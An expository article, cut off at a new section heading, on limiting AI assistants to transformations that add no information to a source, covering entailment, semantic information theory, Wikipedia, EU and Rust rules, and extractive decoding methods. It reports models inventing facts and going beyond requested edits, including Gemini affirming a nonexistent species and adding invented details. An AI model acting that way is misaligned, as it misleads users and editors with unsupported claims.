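# Limiting AI assistants to transformations that add no information

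## What it means for an assistant to add nothing

An information-non-increasing transformation changes a text without adding information that the original lacks. Condensing a report, putting a letter into plainer words and reordering the paragraphs of an essay can all be such transformations. An AI assistant limited to them takes everything it states from the text it is given, the source, and adds no facts, figures or arguments of its own. Researchers on automatic summarization, information theorists and philosophers of language have each worked out part of this restriction, usually for another purpose and in their own vocabulary, but it has no founding paper.

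The following source is short enough to check by eye:

> The Dover ferry office sold 1,200 tickets to Calais on Saturday and 900 on Sunday. On Monday high winds kept the boats in port.

An assistant might produce any of these sentences from it:

- a copy: "On Monday high winds kept the boats in port."
- a paraphrase: "The boats stayed in port on Monday because of high winds."
- a total: "The office sold 2,100 tickets to Calais over Saturday and Sunday."
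- a true outside fact: "Calais is in France."
- a false outside fact: "Calais is in Belgium."

The copy and the paraphrase add nothing. The total also adds nothing, even though its number appears nowhere in the source, because it must be right if the source is right. Logicians call this relation entailment. An addition is anything the output asserts that the source does not support, whether true or false. The source does not establish which country Calais is in, so both sentences about Calais are additions.

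### The two supplies of a model's text

Large language models, the programs behind current AI assistants, write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim describe the process in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026). The model scores every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities that sum to one, and selects or samples the next token from them. It then adds that token to the text and repeats the calculation. The probability of a passage is therefore p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) and so on, where each factor is the probability of a token given all the tokens before it.

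The scores are determined by the text so far, which includes the source and the user's instructions, and by the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusted while the model processed very large amounts of text. Augenstein (2026), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, calls what the text supplies contextual knowledge and what the parameters supply parametric knowledge.

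Additions come from the second supply, the model's parameters. Once a model has written "Calais is in", nothing in the ferry report indicates the next word, and the parameters make "France" far more likely than "Belgium". For a village that the training data rarely mentioned, the parameters may make the wrong country more likely, and the sentence will read just as smoothly. Nobody can simply switch this supply off, because the model uses the same parameters for the grammar and vocabulary of a paraphrase.

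An experimenter can find out whether an answer came from the document or from the model's training by editing the document and asking again. *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control* (2026) uses matched documents that differ in the evidence on which the answer depends, and relates the model's responses to the answer it prefers without a document. In tests of this kind, models mostly follow the document. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) gave five models a single passage that conflicted with their training, and four of them followed the passage between 94% and 100% of the time. Even an irrelevant passage makes a model less likely to give the answer it learned in training. A model may correctly name the director of *The Dark Knight*, then abandon the answer when a passage about medieval poetry precedes the question. The same paper cites earlier tests on six models that found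 this in more than 60% of such cases.

The exceptions arise in two known ways inside the network. Attention heads, which carry material forward from earlier text, can stop drawing on the source during generation, or the feed-forward layers can overwrite the source material with trained knowledge. Augenstein reports that a manipulated passage easily changed a model's answers about facts that never vary, but had less effect on answers about facts that change over time or depend on viewpoint. Users would want the opposite, since a document is most useful on matters that have changed since training. Models were also less faithful to long documents.

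In all these experiments, the source contradicts what the model learned in training, but many additions involve no such contradiction. The ferry report doesn't give Calais's location, so nothing in it conflicts with what the model learned.

### Faithfulness, truth and omission

An output is faithful if it agrees with its source and true if it agrees with the facts. Researchers often call truth in this sense factuality, and *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026) uses "faithfulness" and "factuality" in these senses. An output can be faithful without being true. If the ferry office miscounted and really sold 800 tickets on Sunday, the total of 2,100 is false even though it is faithful. An output can also be true but unfaithful, as "Calais is in France" is here.

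*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) includes an example of a sentence with both a correct addition and a false one. The researchers gave several early models a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith, who had just won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The article never mentions the year of the election. One model wrote of the "2016 London mayoral election", which was correct, and the journalist's own summary also contained the year. But the model named the candidate as "Conservative MP Zac Goldwin", who did not exist. By the researchers' definition, the year and the surname are both extrinsic hallucinations, meaning material that the document does not introduce. They call an error intrinsic when a model combines words from the document wrongly, as when another summary described Sadiq Khan, whom the article mentions as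 a rival, as a former mayor. Some later authors reserve "intrinsic" for statements that contradict the source, which would exclude this example because the article merely gives no support for Khan's having been mayor. Under the restriction, all of these are additions, whichever definition is used. Paraphrases are not additions, and neither is anything a reader can infer from the document, which Maynez and colleagues also exclude from their definition of hallucination.

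Whether a true addition is a fault depends on the job. Maynez and colleagues accept additions that improve a summary, provided they are correct given the document and the relevant background knowledge. A good sports report, they note, draws on an understanding of the game. They also say that their field had reached no consensus on this. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of standard can matter. It compares human summaries with those of five recent models on five collections of documents. When claims were checked against the source alone, the human summaries scored below the average of the models on one collection, science news, where the instructions invited writers to explain technical terms. When claims were checked against outside knowledge instead, the human summaries recovered. Liu and colleagues' explanation is that human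 writers more often add context on purpose, while models more often fabricate. The restriction applies whatever the purpose of an addition, so an assistant under it may not explain a technical term that the source leaves unexplained.

The restriction also doesn't cover omissions, which are things in the source that the output leaves out. Each of the five ferry sentences omits a lot, and an assistant that returned an empty page would still satisfy the restriction. Judging the quality of a summary therefore requires a separate measure, coverage, which is the share of the source's important content that appears in the output.

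### Why the quantity of information is the wrong test

"Adds no information" could naturally be defined by amount, so that the output may contain no more information than the source. A theorem in information theory seems to match this definition exactly.

Let X be some state of affairs, Y a source that describes it, and Z an output made from Y. The entropy H(X) is the average uncertainty about X, measured in bits, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen Y. The difference between them, I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y), is the mutual information between X and Y. The three variables form a Markov chain, written X → Y → Z, when Z depends on X only through Y, so that p(x, y, z) = p(x) p(y|x) p(z|y). The data-processing inequality states that in every such chain

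I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) point out that the processing may be random as well as deterministic. So by this measure, no rewriting of a report can give a reader more information about the events than the report did.

Suppose a program appends the sentence "The office closed for good on Tuesday" to every text it receives, and this sentence is false. Let X be whether the boats sailed on Monday, with even odds, and suppose the report Y always states this accurately. Then H(X) and I(X;Y) are both 1 bit. Anyone can recover the report from the program's output Z by deleting the last sentence, so I(X;Z) is also 1 bit, and the inequality holds. The false sentence doesn't change these figures because it always appears, and an event of probability 1 carries log(1/1) = 0 bits.

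Noël (2026), in *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation*, describes two other channels that show how little the theorem forbids. The first replaces each of three messages with a different one according to a fixed table. A second table can reverse the change, so the channel neither destroys nor creates information. A program that swapped "sailed" and "stayed in port" in every report would work the same way, and it would turn every true report of whether a ship sailed into a false one. The other channel tosses a coin and encodes the result in the message, so that the receiver can read both. The output contains more information than the input, but the extra information is about the coin, and the inequality limits only information about X.

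The theorem also requires that Z depend only on Y and chance, a condition language models do not meet. Let X now be whether the boats sailed on Monday and whether they sailed on Tuesday, two independent facts with even odds. The report covers only Monday, so I(X;Y) is 1 bit. If the model's training data included Tuesday's harbour log, an output that correctly gives both days has I(X;Z) = 2 bits. This does not refute the theorem, because X → Y → Z was not a Markov chain. If W stands for what training left in the parameters, then I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y,W), and both sides are 2 bits here. Zenil and colleagues state the inequality in this broader form, where all the inputs to the processing together set the ceiling. When a trained model is one of those inputs, the ceiling can be very high.

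A checker that enforced I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y) would thus pass the invented closure and reject the correct statement about Tuesday. It also couldn't be applied to a single document and its summary, which is the usual case, because mutual information is an average over a whole distribution of texts. *COSMIC* (2024), a method for evaluating summarizers, applies mutual information to the summaries a system generates for a distribution of source texts. That is a reasonable way to measure how much the summaries omit from the sources, rather than what they add.

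### Content as the cases a statement rules out

A better test starts from what a statement rules out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Information* (2014) illustrates this with an example from the logician Johan van Benthem. A waiter brings an espresso and a soda to a table for two and asks who ordered the soda. The answer rules out the only other arrangement, so the waiter can hand over the espresso without asking again.

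In *An Outline of a Theory of Semantic Information* (1952), the philosophers Carnap and Bar-Hillel turned this idea into a theory of information that deals with meaning. They separated the information in a sentence, which they treated as a set, from the amount of information, which is a number. Their running example is a census of three people, each male or female and young or old, which allows 64 possible cases. The sentence "a is male and young, and b is female and young" leaves four of them open and rules out the other 60, which make up its content. *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines the content of a sentence in modern terms as the set of possible worlds in which the sentence is false.

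Carnap and Bar-Hillel required that, in any theory of this sort, the information in one sentence includes the information in another exactly when the first entails the second. Content meets this requirement. If a source S entails an output T, S already rules out every case that T rules out. If S does not entail T, then T rules out at least one case that S allows. So T adds nothing to S exactly when S entails T.

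Three yes/no facts are enough to show how this test differs from a count of bits. Let A, B and C be the statements that the boats sailed on Saturday, Sunday and Monday, respectively. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases. If all eight are equally likely, a statement that is true in n of them carries log₂(8/n) bits.

| Statement | Cases left open | Cases ruled out | Amount | Entailed by "A and B"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
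| A and B (the source) | 2 | 6 | 2 bits | yes |
| A | 4 | 4 | 1 bit | yes |
| A or C | 6 | 2 | 0.42 bits | yes |
| A and C | 2 | 6 | 2 bits | no |
| C | 4 | 4 | 1 bit | no |

The source leaves two cases, one in which the boats also sailed on Monday and one in which they did not. "A" leaves those two and two more, so it is weaker than the source and adds nothing. "A and C" also leaves two cases and carries the same 2 bits as the source, but it adds information because it rules out a case the source allowed, in which the boats sailed on Saturday and Sunday and stayed in port on Monday. "C" alone carries only half as much information as the source and still adds information. Carnap and Bar-Hillel allowed for this by requiring that one sentence carry at least as much information as another "if (but not only if)" its content includes the other's.

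They also defined the excess information of one sentence over another, which identifies what the output adds. It consists of the cases that the source and output together rule out, minus those that the source rules out alone. If the source is "A and B" and the output is "A and C", together they rule out seven of the eight cases. The source alone rules out six, so the output adds only the exclusion of the seventh, a Monday in port.

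Content in this sense does not have to be true. Carnap and Bar-Hillel wrote that a false sentence "which happens to say much is thereby highly informative", which suits a restriction concerned with faithfulness to the source. But a self-contradictory sentence rules out every case, so it has the largest possible content and entails everything. Under a strict reading of the restriction, a report that gave Sunday's sales as 900 in one paragraph and 600 in another would permit any output. A workable rule has to handle such passages separately, perhaps by letting the assistant give both figures but infer nothing from their combination. The philosopher Luciano Floridi avoids the paradox by counting only true statements as information, but that is little help to an assistant that has only the source and cannot check whether it is true.

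It is harder to decide how much background knowledge to count as part of the source. If Calais is in France in every case under consideration, then "Calais is in France" rules out nothing and cannot be an addition. Maynez and colleagues in effect take this position, since they ask for entailment from the document and the relevant background knowledge together. The restriction needs a much narrower background, which includes the meanings of words and the rules of arithmetic but not geography. The boundary is not perfectly sharp. For example, "Weekend sales came to 2,100" relies on a convention about which days make up a weekend, which varies between countries.

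Carnap and Bar-Hillel worked with tiny artificial languages whose cases they could list. English has no such list, so in practice a person or a program must judge whether a source entails a sentence, and such programs are fallible. Entailment also covers only what a sentence asserts, so an entailed sentence can still suggest something false to its reader.

### Deductions, and three strengths of the restriction

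A standard based on entailment allows statements that may surprise the person who wrote the source. On Carnap and Bar-Hillel's theory, "17 × 19 = 323" carries no information, and neither does the theorem that the three medians of a triangle meet in one point, given the axioms of Euclidean geometry. They had in mind an "ideal" receiver who has a perfect memory and knows all of logic and mathematics, along with every consequence of every fact. They conceded that such a sentence might carry a rather high amount of information for an actual person. Philosophers call this problem the scandal of deduction, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accounts of information have yet to explain why a valid inference can be informative. Jaakko Hintikka made the best-known attempt at an explanation, but it did not succeed.

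Recent work on machine learning addresses the gap by measuring information relative to a limited observer. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) defines information by how much better a learner with incomplete knowledge can predict one thing after seeing another. The data-processing inequality fails for this quantity because processing can make a fact easier to extract. The paper's example is BERT, an early language model that converts a sentence into lists of numbers. These numbers provably contain the same information about any task as the sentence, but other programs perform much better when given the numbers instead of the sentence. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data, and shows that computation alone can increase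 it. Its motivating cases include mathematicians, who derive new knowledge from axioms with no outside information, and AlphaZero, a program that reached superhuman play in board games from little more than the rules.

Summaries are useful because readers have limited time and attention. A reader with unlimited amounts of both would gain nothing from one. A total of 2,100 tickets saves a little effort, while the conclusion that a company cannot pay its debts, deduced from three hundred pages of accounts, may be news to its own directors. Whether the accounts already contained this conclusion is open to dispute, and how strict the restriction is depends on the answer.

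*The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin, 2024) defines kinds of output that add no information to their sources. It studies systems that answer questions with citations, and classifies each sentence u of an answer by its relation to Q, the quotations it cites. An extractive output consists of the quotations themselves. A paraphrased sentence conveys the same information as its quotations, so each entails the other (Q ⇔ u). An entailed sentence conveys no more than its quotations (Q ⇒ u), and may omit details or steps of reasoning. Abstractive text, by contrast, may contain claims that no quotation supports.

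The strictest form of the restriction permits only copying. It allows the first of the five ferry sentences, and a user who wants to check the result only has to make sure that no passage has lost its context. A paraphrase rule also allows the reworded sentence about the winds, but the user must then also check that the rewording kept the meaning. This rule requires each output sentence to be equivalent to the passage it restates, so it excludes the total, because 2,100 does not entail 1,200 and 900. It also excludes trimming a sentence, though the assistant may leave out a whole one. The loosest form permits anything the source entails, including the total and the trimmed sentence. None of the three forms allows either statement about Calais.

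The loosest form suits ordinary condensing best, since most condensing discards detail from within sentences. How much it restrains an assistant depends on what the source contains and how far the assistant can reason. Little follows from the ferry report beyond some arithmetic. If the source is the axioms of geometry, the assistant may output the theorem about medians and every other consequence of the axioms, including any that nobody has yet proved. Under the paraphrase rule, the same assistant could only restate the axioms.

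## Rules that let AI edit text but not add to it

Some institutions already apply a version of this restriction to people who write with AI. The best known is the English Wikipedia, whose volunteer editors voted on 20 March 2026 to tighten their rules. The vote was 40 to 2, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models now prohibits using a model "to generate or rewrite article content", with two exceptions. Editors may use a model to translate articles from another language's Wikipedia, under separate guidance, and to suggest corrections to their own writing.

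The second exception lets an editor adopt some of a model's suggestions after reviewing them, provided the model "does not introduce content of its own". The text at first allowed "refinements", but within a week editors had narrowed this to "basic copyedits", the wording in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). According to Wikipedia's information page on large language models, basic copyedits cover spelling, punctuation, capital letters, simple formatting and very small changes of style, such as cutting redundant words or splitting an overlong sentence. Anything that needs fundamental rephrasing counts as rewriting, which remains forbidden.

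Wikipedia's rule is stricter than a ban on adding information, because editors may not put a model's paraphrase into an article, even a faithful one.

### The case for Wikipedia's rule

Wikipedia's readers must be able to check an article's statements against published sources. A model's additions come from its parameters, so there may be no source to check. In an example on the information page, someone told Google's Gemini that greater-toothed pademelons "can be seen in wildlife preserves in Queensland". Pademelons are small relatives of the kangaroo, but the greater-toothed species does not exist. Gemini confirmed the statement and added that the animals are shy and nocturnal, and that a visitor might find their tracks or hear them rustling in the bushes at night. These details belong to a real kind of pademelon, which the Australian Museum describes in an article.

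An editor who knew little about marsupials would have no reason to doubt any of this. Checking a few sentences is a weak safeguard, because an editor who finds nothing wrong in them tends to accept the rest. If one sentence in ten is false and the errors fall at random, someone who checks five sentences has a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of finding no error. The information page calls the same proportion "a huge problem in an encyclopedia".

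Wiki Education, a nonprofit that trains new Wikipedia editors, examined articles that detection software had flagged as AI-written. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports that in most of them, nearly every cited sentence failed verification, meaning that the cited source did not support it. Flagged articles are not a random sample of what people write with AI, and careful users are probably rarer among them. But the finding shows that a citation offers little protection when a model has written the sentence it is attached to.

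A model produces an article in seconds, but the volunteers who check it for such errors have to open and read each source. Ilyas Lebleu, the editor who proposed the guideline, told 404 Media that reports about AI-related problems had multiplied and that "editors were being overwhelmed". In early March, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist had written several articles and edited others. Lebleu was concerned that such agents can run all day and disrupt the site on a scale no human editor could match (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*).

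Copyediting one's own text avoids most of this burden. The writer has presumably read the sources, knows what each sentence was meant to say, and can compare the old wording with the new. The guideline still requires a review, warning that models "can go beyond what you ask of them" and change the meaning until the cited sources no longer support it. Suppose an editor has written "On Monday high winds kept the boats in port" and cited a harbour log. Asked only to tidy the paragraph, a model returns "On Monday a storm closed the port." The new sentence reads well and keeps the citation, but the log records neither a storm nor a closure.

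A model can also damage text without adding anything to it. The information page notes that a sentence may be unusually long for a good reason, or an article may use a particular name deliberately, and that the reason may not be available to the model.

Wikipedia had a related rule long before language models. Its ban on original research covers any analysis or synthesis of published material that reaches a conclusion the sources do not state. This is stricter than requiring that the sources entail each claim. An editor who deduced from a company's accounts that it could not pay its debts could not add that conclusion to an article until a reliable source had published it, even if the reasoning was sound.

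### Why agreement took three years

Wikipedia editors began drafting a policy on language models in 2023, when many considered a ban too harsh because the tools saved them so much work. The first guideline to pass, on 24 November 2025, was very short. It stated that models "should not be used to generate new Wikipedia articles from scratch", as quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (Willison (2025)). It did not mention new paragraphs in existing articles. Adair reports that many editors regarded it as a placeholder. A proposal for a more substantial replacement then failed, although the discussion's closing note found "consensus for better guidelines" in the spirit of the draft.

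Most of the difficulty was in deciding where editing ends and writing begins. *The Wikimedia Foundation, Wikipedia, and Artificial Intelligence*, which predates the March vote, describes a stalemate. The more permissive side kept warning of a ban on AI grammar checks, which the paper's author considers a straw man, while the other side struggled to find even a minimal list of forbidden uses that enough editors would support. The March guideline removed the objection by permitting grammar checks. Opinion had also shifted. Lebleu described "holdouts of cautious optimism turning to genuine worry", but still had not expected the proposal to last.

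David Lovett, an editor who writes a newsletter about Wikipedia, told Adair that he liked the spirit of the rule but did not think it strict enough. The guideline also allows editors to ask a model to find repeated information in a long article, suggest an outline or criticise a paragraph, as long as the editor does the writing and treats the advice as unreliable.

### Which edits need a label under EU law

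The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction for another purpose. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output as artificially generated or manipulated, in a form that software can read. Article 50(2) lets a model rewrite a text completely or invent one, so long as the output carries the mark.

Two exceptions in the EU's AI Act deal with editing. One covers systems to the extent that they perform "an assistive function for standard editing". The other covers systems that do not substantially alter the user's input or its meaning. The European Commission explains how to apply them in its *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (20 July 2026). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

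The Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication, which "does not involve generating new content". Spellchecking, grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing, translations and transcriptions of conversations need no mark. Summaries need one, as does any paraphrase or rewriting that changes "style, structure and meaning" beyond small corrections. Article 50(2) doesn't cover systems that only select, rank or arrange existing content, such as those that compile music playlists, or systems for internal analysis that extract and structure data without summarising it. A summary made up entirely of copied sentences seems to fit both the description of content that needs no mark, because it reproduces existing content, and the description of content that needs one, because it is a summary.

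Exempting translations but not summaries makes sense if the test is whether the output still means the same as the input. A good translation passes even though it replaces every word, while a summary fails because it leaves things out, though it may keep most of the original words. The Commission's position on this point is close to the paraphrase form of the restriction.

The resemblance is limited, however. The Commission also exempts colourising a black-and-white picture and filling in pixels to fit an image to a new frame, although the system has to supply colours or pixels that the original lacks. Conversely, a letter rewritten in plainer words may need a mark even if its meaning is intact, because the Commission counts changes of style as well as meaning and leaves the decision to a case-by-case assessment. Both results reflect the purpose of marking, which is to help people distinguish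 AI output from other content and verify where it came from. The Commission evidently judged that filling in a few pixels does little to mislead anyone.

### "But not to create"

Rust's *LLM Usage Policy*, which covers the programming language's main code repository, permits contributors to use models to "analyze, distill, refine, check, suggest, review. But not to create". Its reasons have less to do with false statements than Wikipedia's do. The maintainers want contributors to understand the project in depth and to keep that understanding shared. They also record, as a fact members agree on, that many people find text and code from language models deeply unpleasant to read.

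Whether the policy allows a text therefore depends on where the text came from. The policy bans comments and documentation "originally created by an LLM", however much a person later edits them. A contributor may privately read a model's summary of a long discussion but may not post it as a comment, even if the summary is perfectly faithful. The contributor may quote the summary if it is clearly marked as a model's work and the rest of the comment can stand without it.

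One clause does limit information directly. Programmers often keep instruction files for AI agents alongside their code. Under the policy, such a file may summarise the documentation written for people but "not add new detail". The clause applies whoever writes the file, and it is meant to ensure that nobody has to use a model to find out how the project works.

Contributors may also post "trivial" changes made by a model, if they disclose its use. A change is trivial when there is no other way to write it, or when the alternatives are nearly identical. Fixing a typo and replacing a word with a synonym both qualify. This test is unusually exact, and it differs from entailment. When only one correction is possible, the model makes no choice and so adds nothing of its own. A paraphrase of a paragraph can still fail this test even if it adds no facts, because the model has chosen among thousands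 of possible wordings. The policy is less clear about such a paraphrase when the contributor wrote the original. Its overview lists "refine" among the permitted uses, but the detailed rules on prose for publication mention only trivial changes and translation.

The rules are more lenient for code than for prose. As an experiment, contributors may submit model-written code if a reviewer has agreed in advance, the change is not critical, and both the contributor and the reviewer commit to understanding it fully. If more than half of the changes accepted in any six-week period come from models, the project stops accepting model-written changes for at least ten days.

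### Where the lines fall, and who checks

| Operation | English Wikipedia articles | EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Rust's comments and documentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling and grammar | Yes, on the editor's own writing and after review | No mark | Yes, with disclosure |
| Paraphrase | No | Mark, unless the changes are minor | Synonyms and near-identical wording only, though "refine" suggests more |
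| Summary | No | Mark | For private reading, or as a marked quotation |
| Translation | Yes, under a separate guideline | No mark | Yes, with disclosure, preferably beside the original |

All three sets of rules are lenient about spelling and grammar corrections, but they treat a summary for publication as more than an edit, even if it adds no information. A flawless AI summary of the ferry report would still fall under Wikipedia's ban and the EU's marking requirement.

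Translation is the hardest permitted use to justify as faithful to the original, because the model composes every sentence and a reader who doesn't know the original language cannot check any of them. 404 Media has reported that AI translations of Wikipedia articles swapped sources, added unsourced sentences, or inserted paragraphs based on unrelated material. Rust's maintainers discourage contributors from posting a machine translation alone, because it can introduce misunderstandings and prevents speakers of the original language from offering a better version. They always accept posts that include both texts. Including the original takes almost no effort and would work equally well for summaries and paraphrases.

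Wikipedia relies first on the editor who uses the model to follow the rules. If text is known to come from a model, other editors can act on it without identifying a particular false statement, and whoever adds or restores it must show that it complies with the site's policies. It is difficult to know whether a model wrote the text, and the guideline requires more evidence than style before anyone imposes a sanction, since some people write like a language model. The site also has software that looks for traces of AI use, and since September 2026 its editing tool has warned users who paste text containing metadata from the major chatbots. Such software can establish where a passage came from, but not whether it adds anything to its source.

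Two objections from the debate concern this dependence on people, though both were reported by The Slop, a news site run by AI, whose account deserves some caution. One editor remarked that almost nobody reviews a model's output thoroughly enough, though most people believe they do. Another argued that the guideline rewards those who lie about using AI. Rust's maintainers concede much of the second point, acknowledging that many of their clauses are unenforceable and telling members not to play detective. They aim to remove plausible deniability, so that a contributor must either follow the policy or break it knowingly. Lying about the use of a model brings a warning and, if repeated, possibly a ban.

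The AI Act makes the companies that provide AI systems responsible for marking their output, under the supervision of public authorities. But it too relies on human review. Under Article 50(4), organisations that publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that it is AI-generated, unless a person has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control and someone takes editorial responsibility for it.

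A reviewer can compare two versions of a sentence quite reliably, but is more likely to miss a changed word in a long document, especially when the new version reads better. Software can prevent some of these changes before review. For example, a program that could only delete and rearrange the editor's words could not have described Monday's high winds as a storm.

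## Systems that can only copy, delete and rearrange

Instead of relying on reviewers to find additions after a model has made them, some researchers prefer to build systems that keep additions out of the output. Recski, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *ACL-Verbatim*, argue that a tool loses its purpose in fields such as medicine, law and finance if people must fact-check every generated answer before they can trust it. Ive, Jozsa and colleagues (2026), in *SafeLLM*, likewise aim to have models generate as little text as possible, rather than make them better at generating it.

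The strictest methods make it impossible for a word from outside the source to appear in the output, while the loosest only make such words less likely.

### Pasting passages by number

Extraction builds an output only from passages copied word for word from the source. The safest way to do this is to keep the model from writing the output at all. Software first numbers the passages of the source:

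> 1. The Dover ferry office sold 1,200 tickets to Calais on Saturday and 900 on Sunday.
> 2. On Monday high winds kept the boats in port.

The model reads the numbered text along with the user's question and returns only numbers. Ordinary software then looks up the passages with those numbers and pastes them into the answer. If the user asks what happened on Monday, the model should return "2". If it returned "3", the software would find nothing to paste.

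Yeung proposed this technique for healthcare in *Deterministic Quoting*. Willison explains in a note of the same title that the only way to be sure a model has not altered a text is to keep the text from passing through the model. This guarantees the wording of each pasted passage, but the choice of passages may still be irrelevant, incomplete or misleading.

Ive and colleagues measured how well models choose. They wrote 96 questions about short acute-care guidelines from a London hospital, and compared line numbers with a prompt that told the model to copy out the relevant sentences itself. These are the results for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model:

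| Method | Average length of answer | Share of the reference answer's words recovered | Share of the output's words found in the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model copies sentences | 45 words | 83% | 79% |
| Model names line numbers | 109 words | 94% | 54% |

The line-number answers were more complete, but more than twice as long. Three clinicians who co-wrote the paper compared them with the original guidelines and rated 62.5% "just right". They found minor omissions in 8.3%, no major omissions, and more material than the question needed in another 29%. The paper calls this extra material "additions", but all of it came from the guideline, so it is not an addition in the sense used here. A different prompt, to copy the smallest safe set of sentences, gave shorter answers, but 16.7% of them had major omissions.

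The reference answers for these questions were lines selected from the guidelines, which suits a method that selects lines. For a second set of guidelines, mostly about cancer care, clinicians wrote the reference answers in their own words. On that set, the line-number method recovered only 57% of the words and copying recovered 53%, although some of that drop must be due to different wording rather than missing content.

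Line numbers worked less well on long documents. On national guidelines averaging about 5,000 words, GPT-5-mini's line-number answers ran to 441 words, and only 15% of those words appeared in the reference answers, which averaged 28 words. Giving the model only the most relevant sections, about 800 words, kept the answers to a moderate length. In another design, which did well on the full guidelines, one model call drafted an answer from memory and a second picked out guideline sentences that supported or corrected the draft. Across three models, this recovered 95% to 97% of the medical terms in the reference answers, compared with 85% to 94% for line numbers. Knowledge from training can therefore help a system find the right passage without supplying any of the answer's words. But the second call copied the sentences itself instead of having them pasted in, so exact copying was no longer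 guaranteed.

Recski and colleagues applied extraction to a much larger source, more than 114,000 research papers on language technology. Their system, KR Labs' *Verbatim RAG*, finds passages related to a question and answers only with exact extracts, each linked to its source. The best extractor they tested was a small classifier that labels each token of a passage as relevant or irrelevant, so it cannot write anything. About 65% of the words it selected were relevant, but it found only 45% of the relevant words. Mistral Small, a much larger language model, found 73% of them when prompted to select whole paragraphs, but only 34% of what it selected was relevant.

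Some passages in this test contained no answer. One query was for the number of training examples left after "downsampling" (removing surplus examples) in research on detecting hate speech. A retrieved passage contained many statistics about a dataset but did not mention downsampling. Several extractors returned parts of it anyway, and a reader could easily have mistaken one of its figures for the answer. The test covered only 20 queries, and the researchers labelled the relevant text themselves, so the exact percentages matter less than the kind of failure. The paper's title describes the answers as "hallucination-free", and the wording of each extract does come from a real paper, but more than half of the relevant text could still be missing.

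### Text around the pasted passages

Sentences copied from a source often read badly as an answer, so some systems let a model write the text around them. *KR Labs at ArchEHR-QA 2025* (Kovács, Schmitt and Recski, 2025) describes one that answers questions about hospital patients' records. The system selects sentences from the record, has a model draft a template for the answer, and inserts the sentences into it unchanged.

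One answer from Kovács and colleagues' system began "The emergency salvage repair was performed due to:" and then listed three sentences copied exactly from the patient's record. The first mentioned a ruptured aneurysm, which is a reason to operate. The third described the surgical wound as healing well, so the words "due to" turned it into a false explanation. The researchers acknowledge that their templates can introduce such errors. The competition they entered also limited answers to 75 words, so the system often had a model shorten the result, and the sentences were then no longer certain to be verbatim.

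Commercial quotation features also separate pasted text from generated text. Anthropic's *Citations* documentation describes how software splits a document into sentences and a Claude model marks which of them support each part of its answer. Software then converts these marks into the quoted text and its location. An earlier version stated that the citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers" to the documents. This guarantee applies only to the quotations, because the model writes the answer itself freely. A developer could turn the feature into an extractive system by showing users only the quotations.

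### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding lets the model write, but blocks at each step the words that a rule does not allow. To enforce copying, the program repeats four operations for every word:

1. List the words that continue some passage of the source.
2. Set the probability of every other word to zero.
3. Rescale the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one.
4. Choose the next word from them.

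Suppose a model is summarising the ferry report and has written "The". For simplicity, treat whole words as tokens and ignore capital letters. The word "the" occurs twice in the report, followed once by "Dover" and once by "boats". With invented probabilities, the step looks like this:

| Next word | Model's probability | Follows "the" in the source? | Probability after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
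| ferry | 0.45 | no | 0 |
| boats | 0.30 | yes | 0.75 |
| weather | 0.10 | no | 0 |
| Dover | 0.10 | yes | 0.25 |
| all others | 0.05 | no | 0 |

The two allowed words had a combined probability of 0.40, so the program divides each word's probability by 0.40. It excludes "ferry", even though the model gave it the highest probability and it appears in the report, because it never directly follows "the" there.

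If the program picks "boats", the model will probably favour "stayed" or "were" as the next word, but the report allows only "in". Rescaling raises the probability of "in" to 100%, even if the model gave it only 1%, and the output becomes "The boats in port." This is faithful to the report's wording but ungrammatical, because the program applies the rule one word at a time without checking what can follow each choice. A program that compares several possible continuations before choosing can avoid some of these errors, but it needs more computation.

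The method's guarantee depends on where a new passage may begin. If the program may jump to another part of the source after any word, it can join "The Dover ferry office" to "kept the boats in port". The combined sentence means that the office kept the boats in port, when in fact the wind did. By the standard of entailment this is an addition, even though every word is copied from the source. Allowing jumps only between whole sentences prevents this error. The guarantee is then the same as for pasting by number, which is simpler and also works with commercial models that don't let the user control word probabilities.

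Developers use constrained decoding more often to enforce a format than to enforce copying, and enforcing a format doesn't ensure that quotations are accurate. *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026) tests a system that extracts parents' concerns from interviews, each with a quotation, to help teachers write education plans. The researchers ran their trained model with and without a grammar that fixed its output format. 87.4% of the quotations matched the transcript with the grammar, and 89.2% matched without it. The grammar ensured that the output had a place for each quotation, but it didn't restrict the quotation's wording.

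### Keeping, deleting and inserting from a short list

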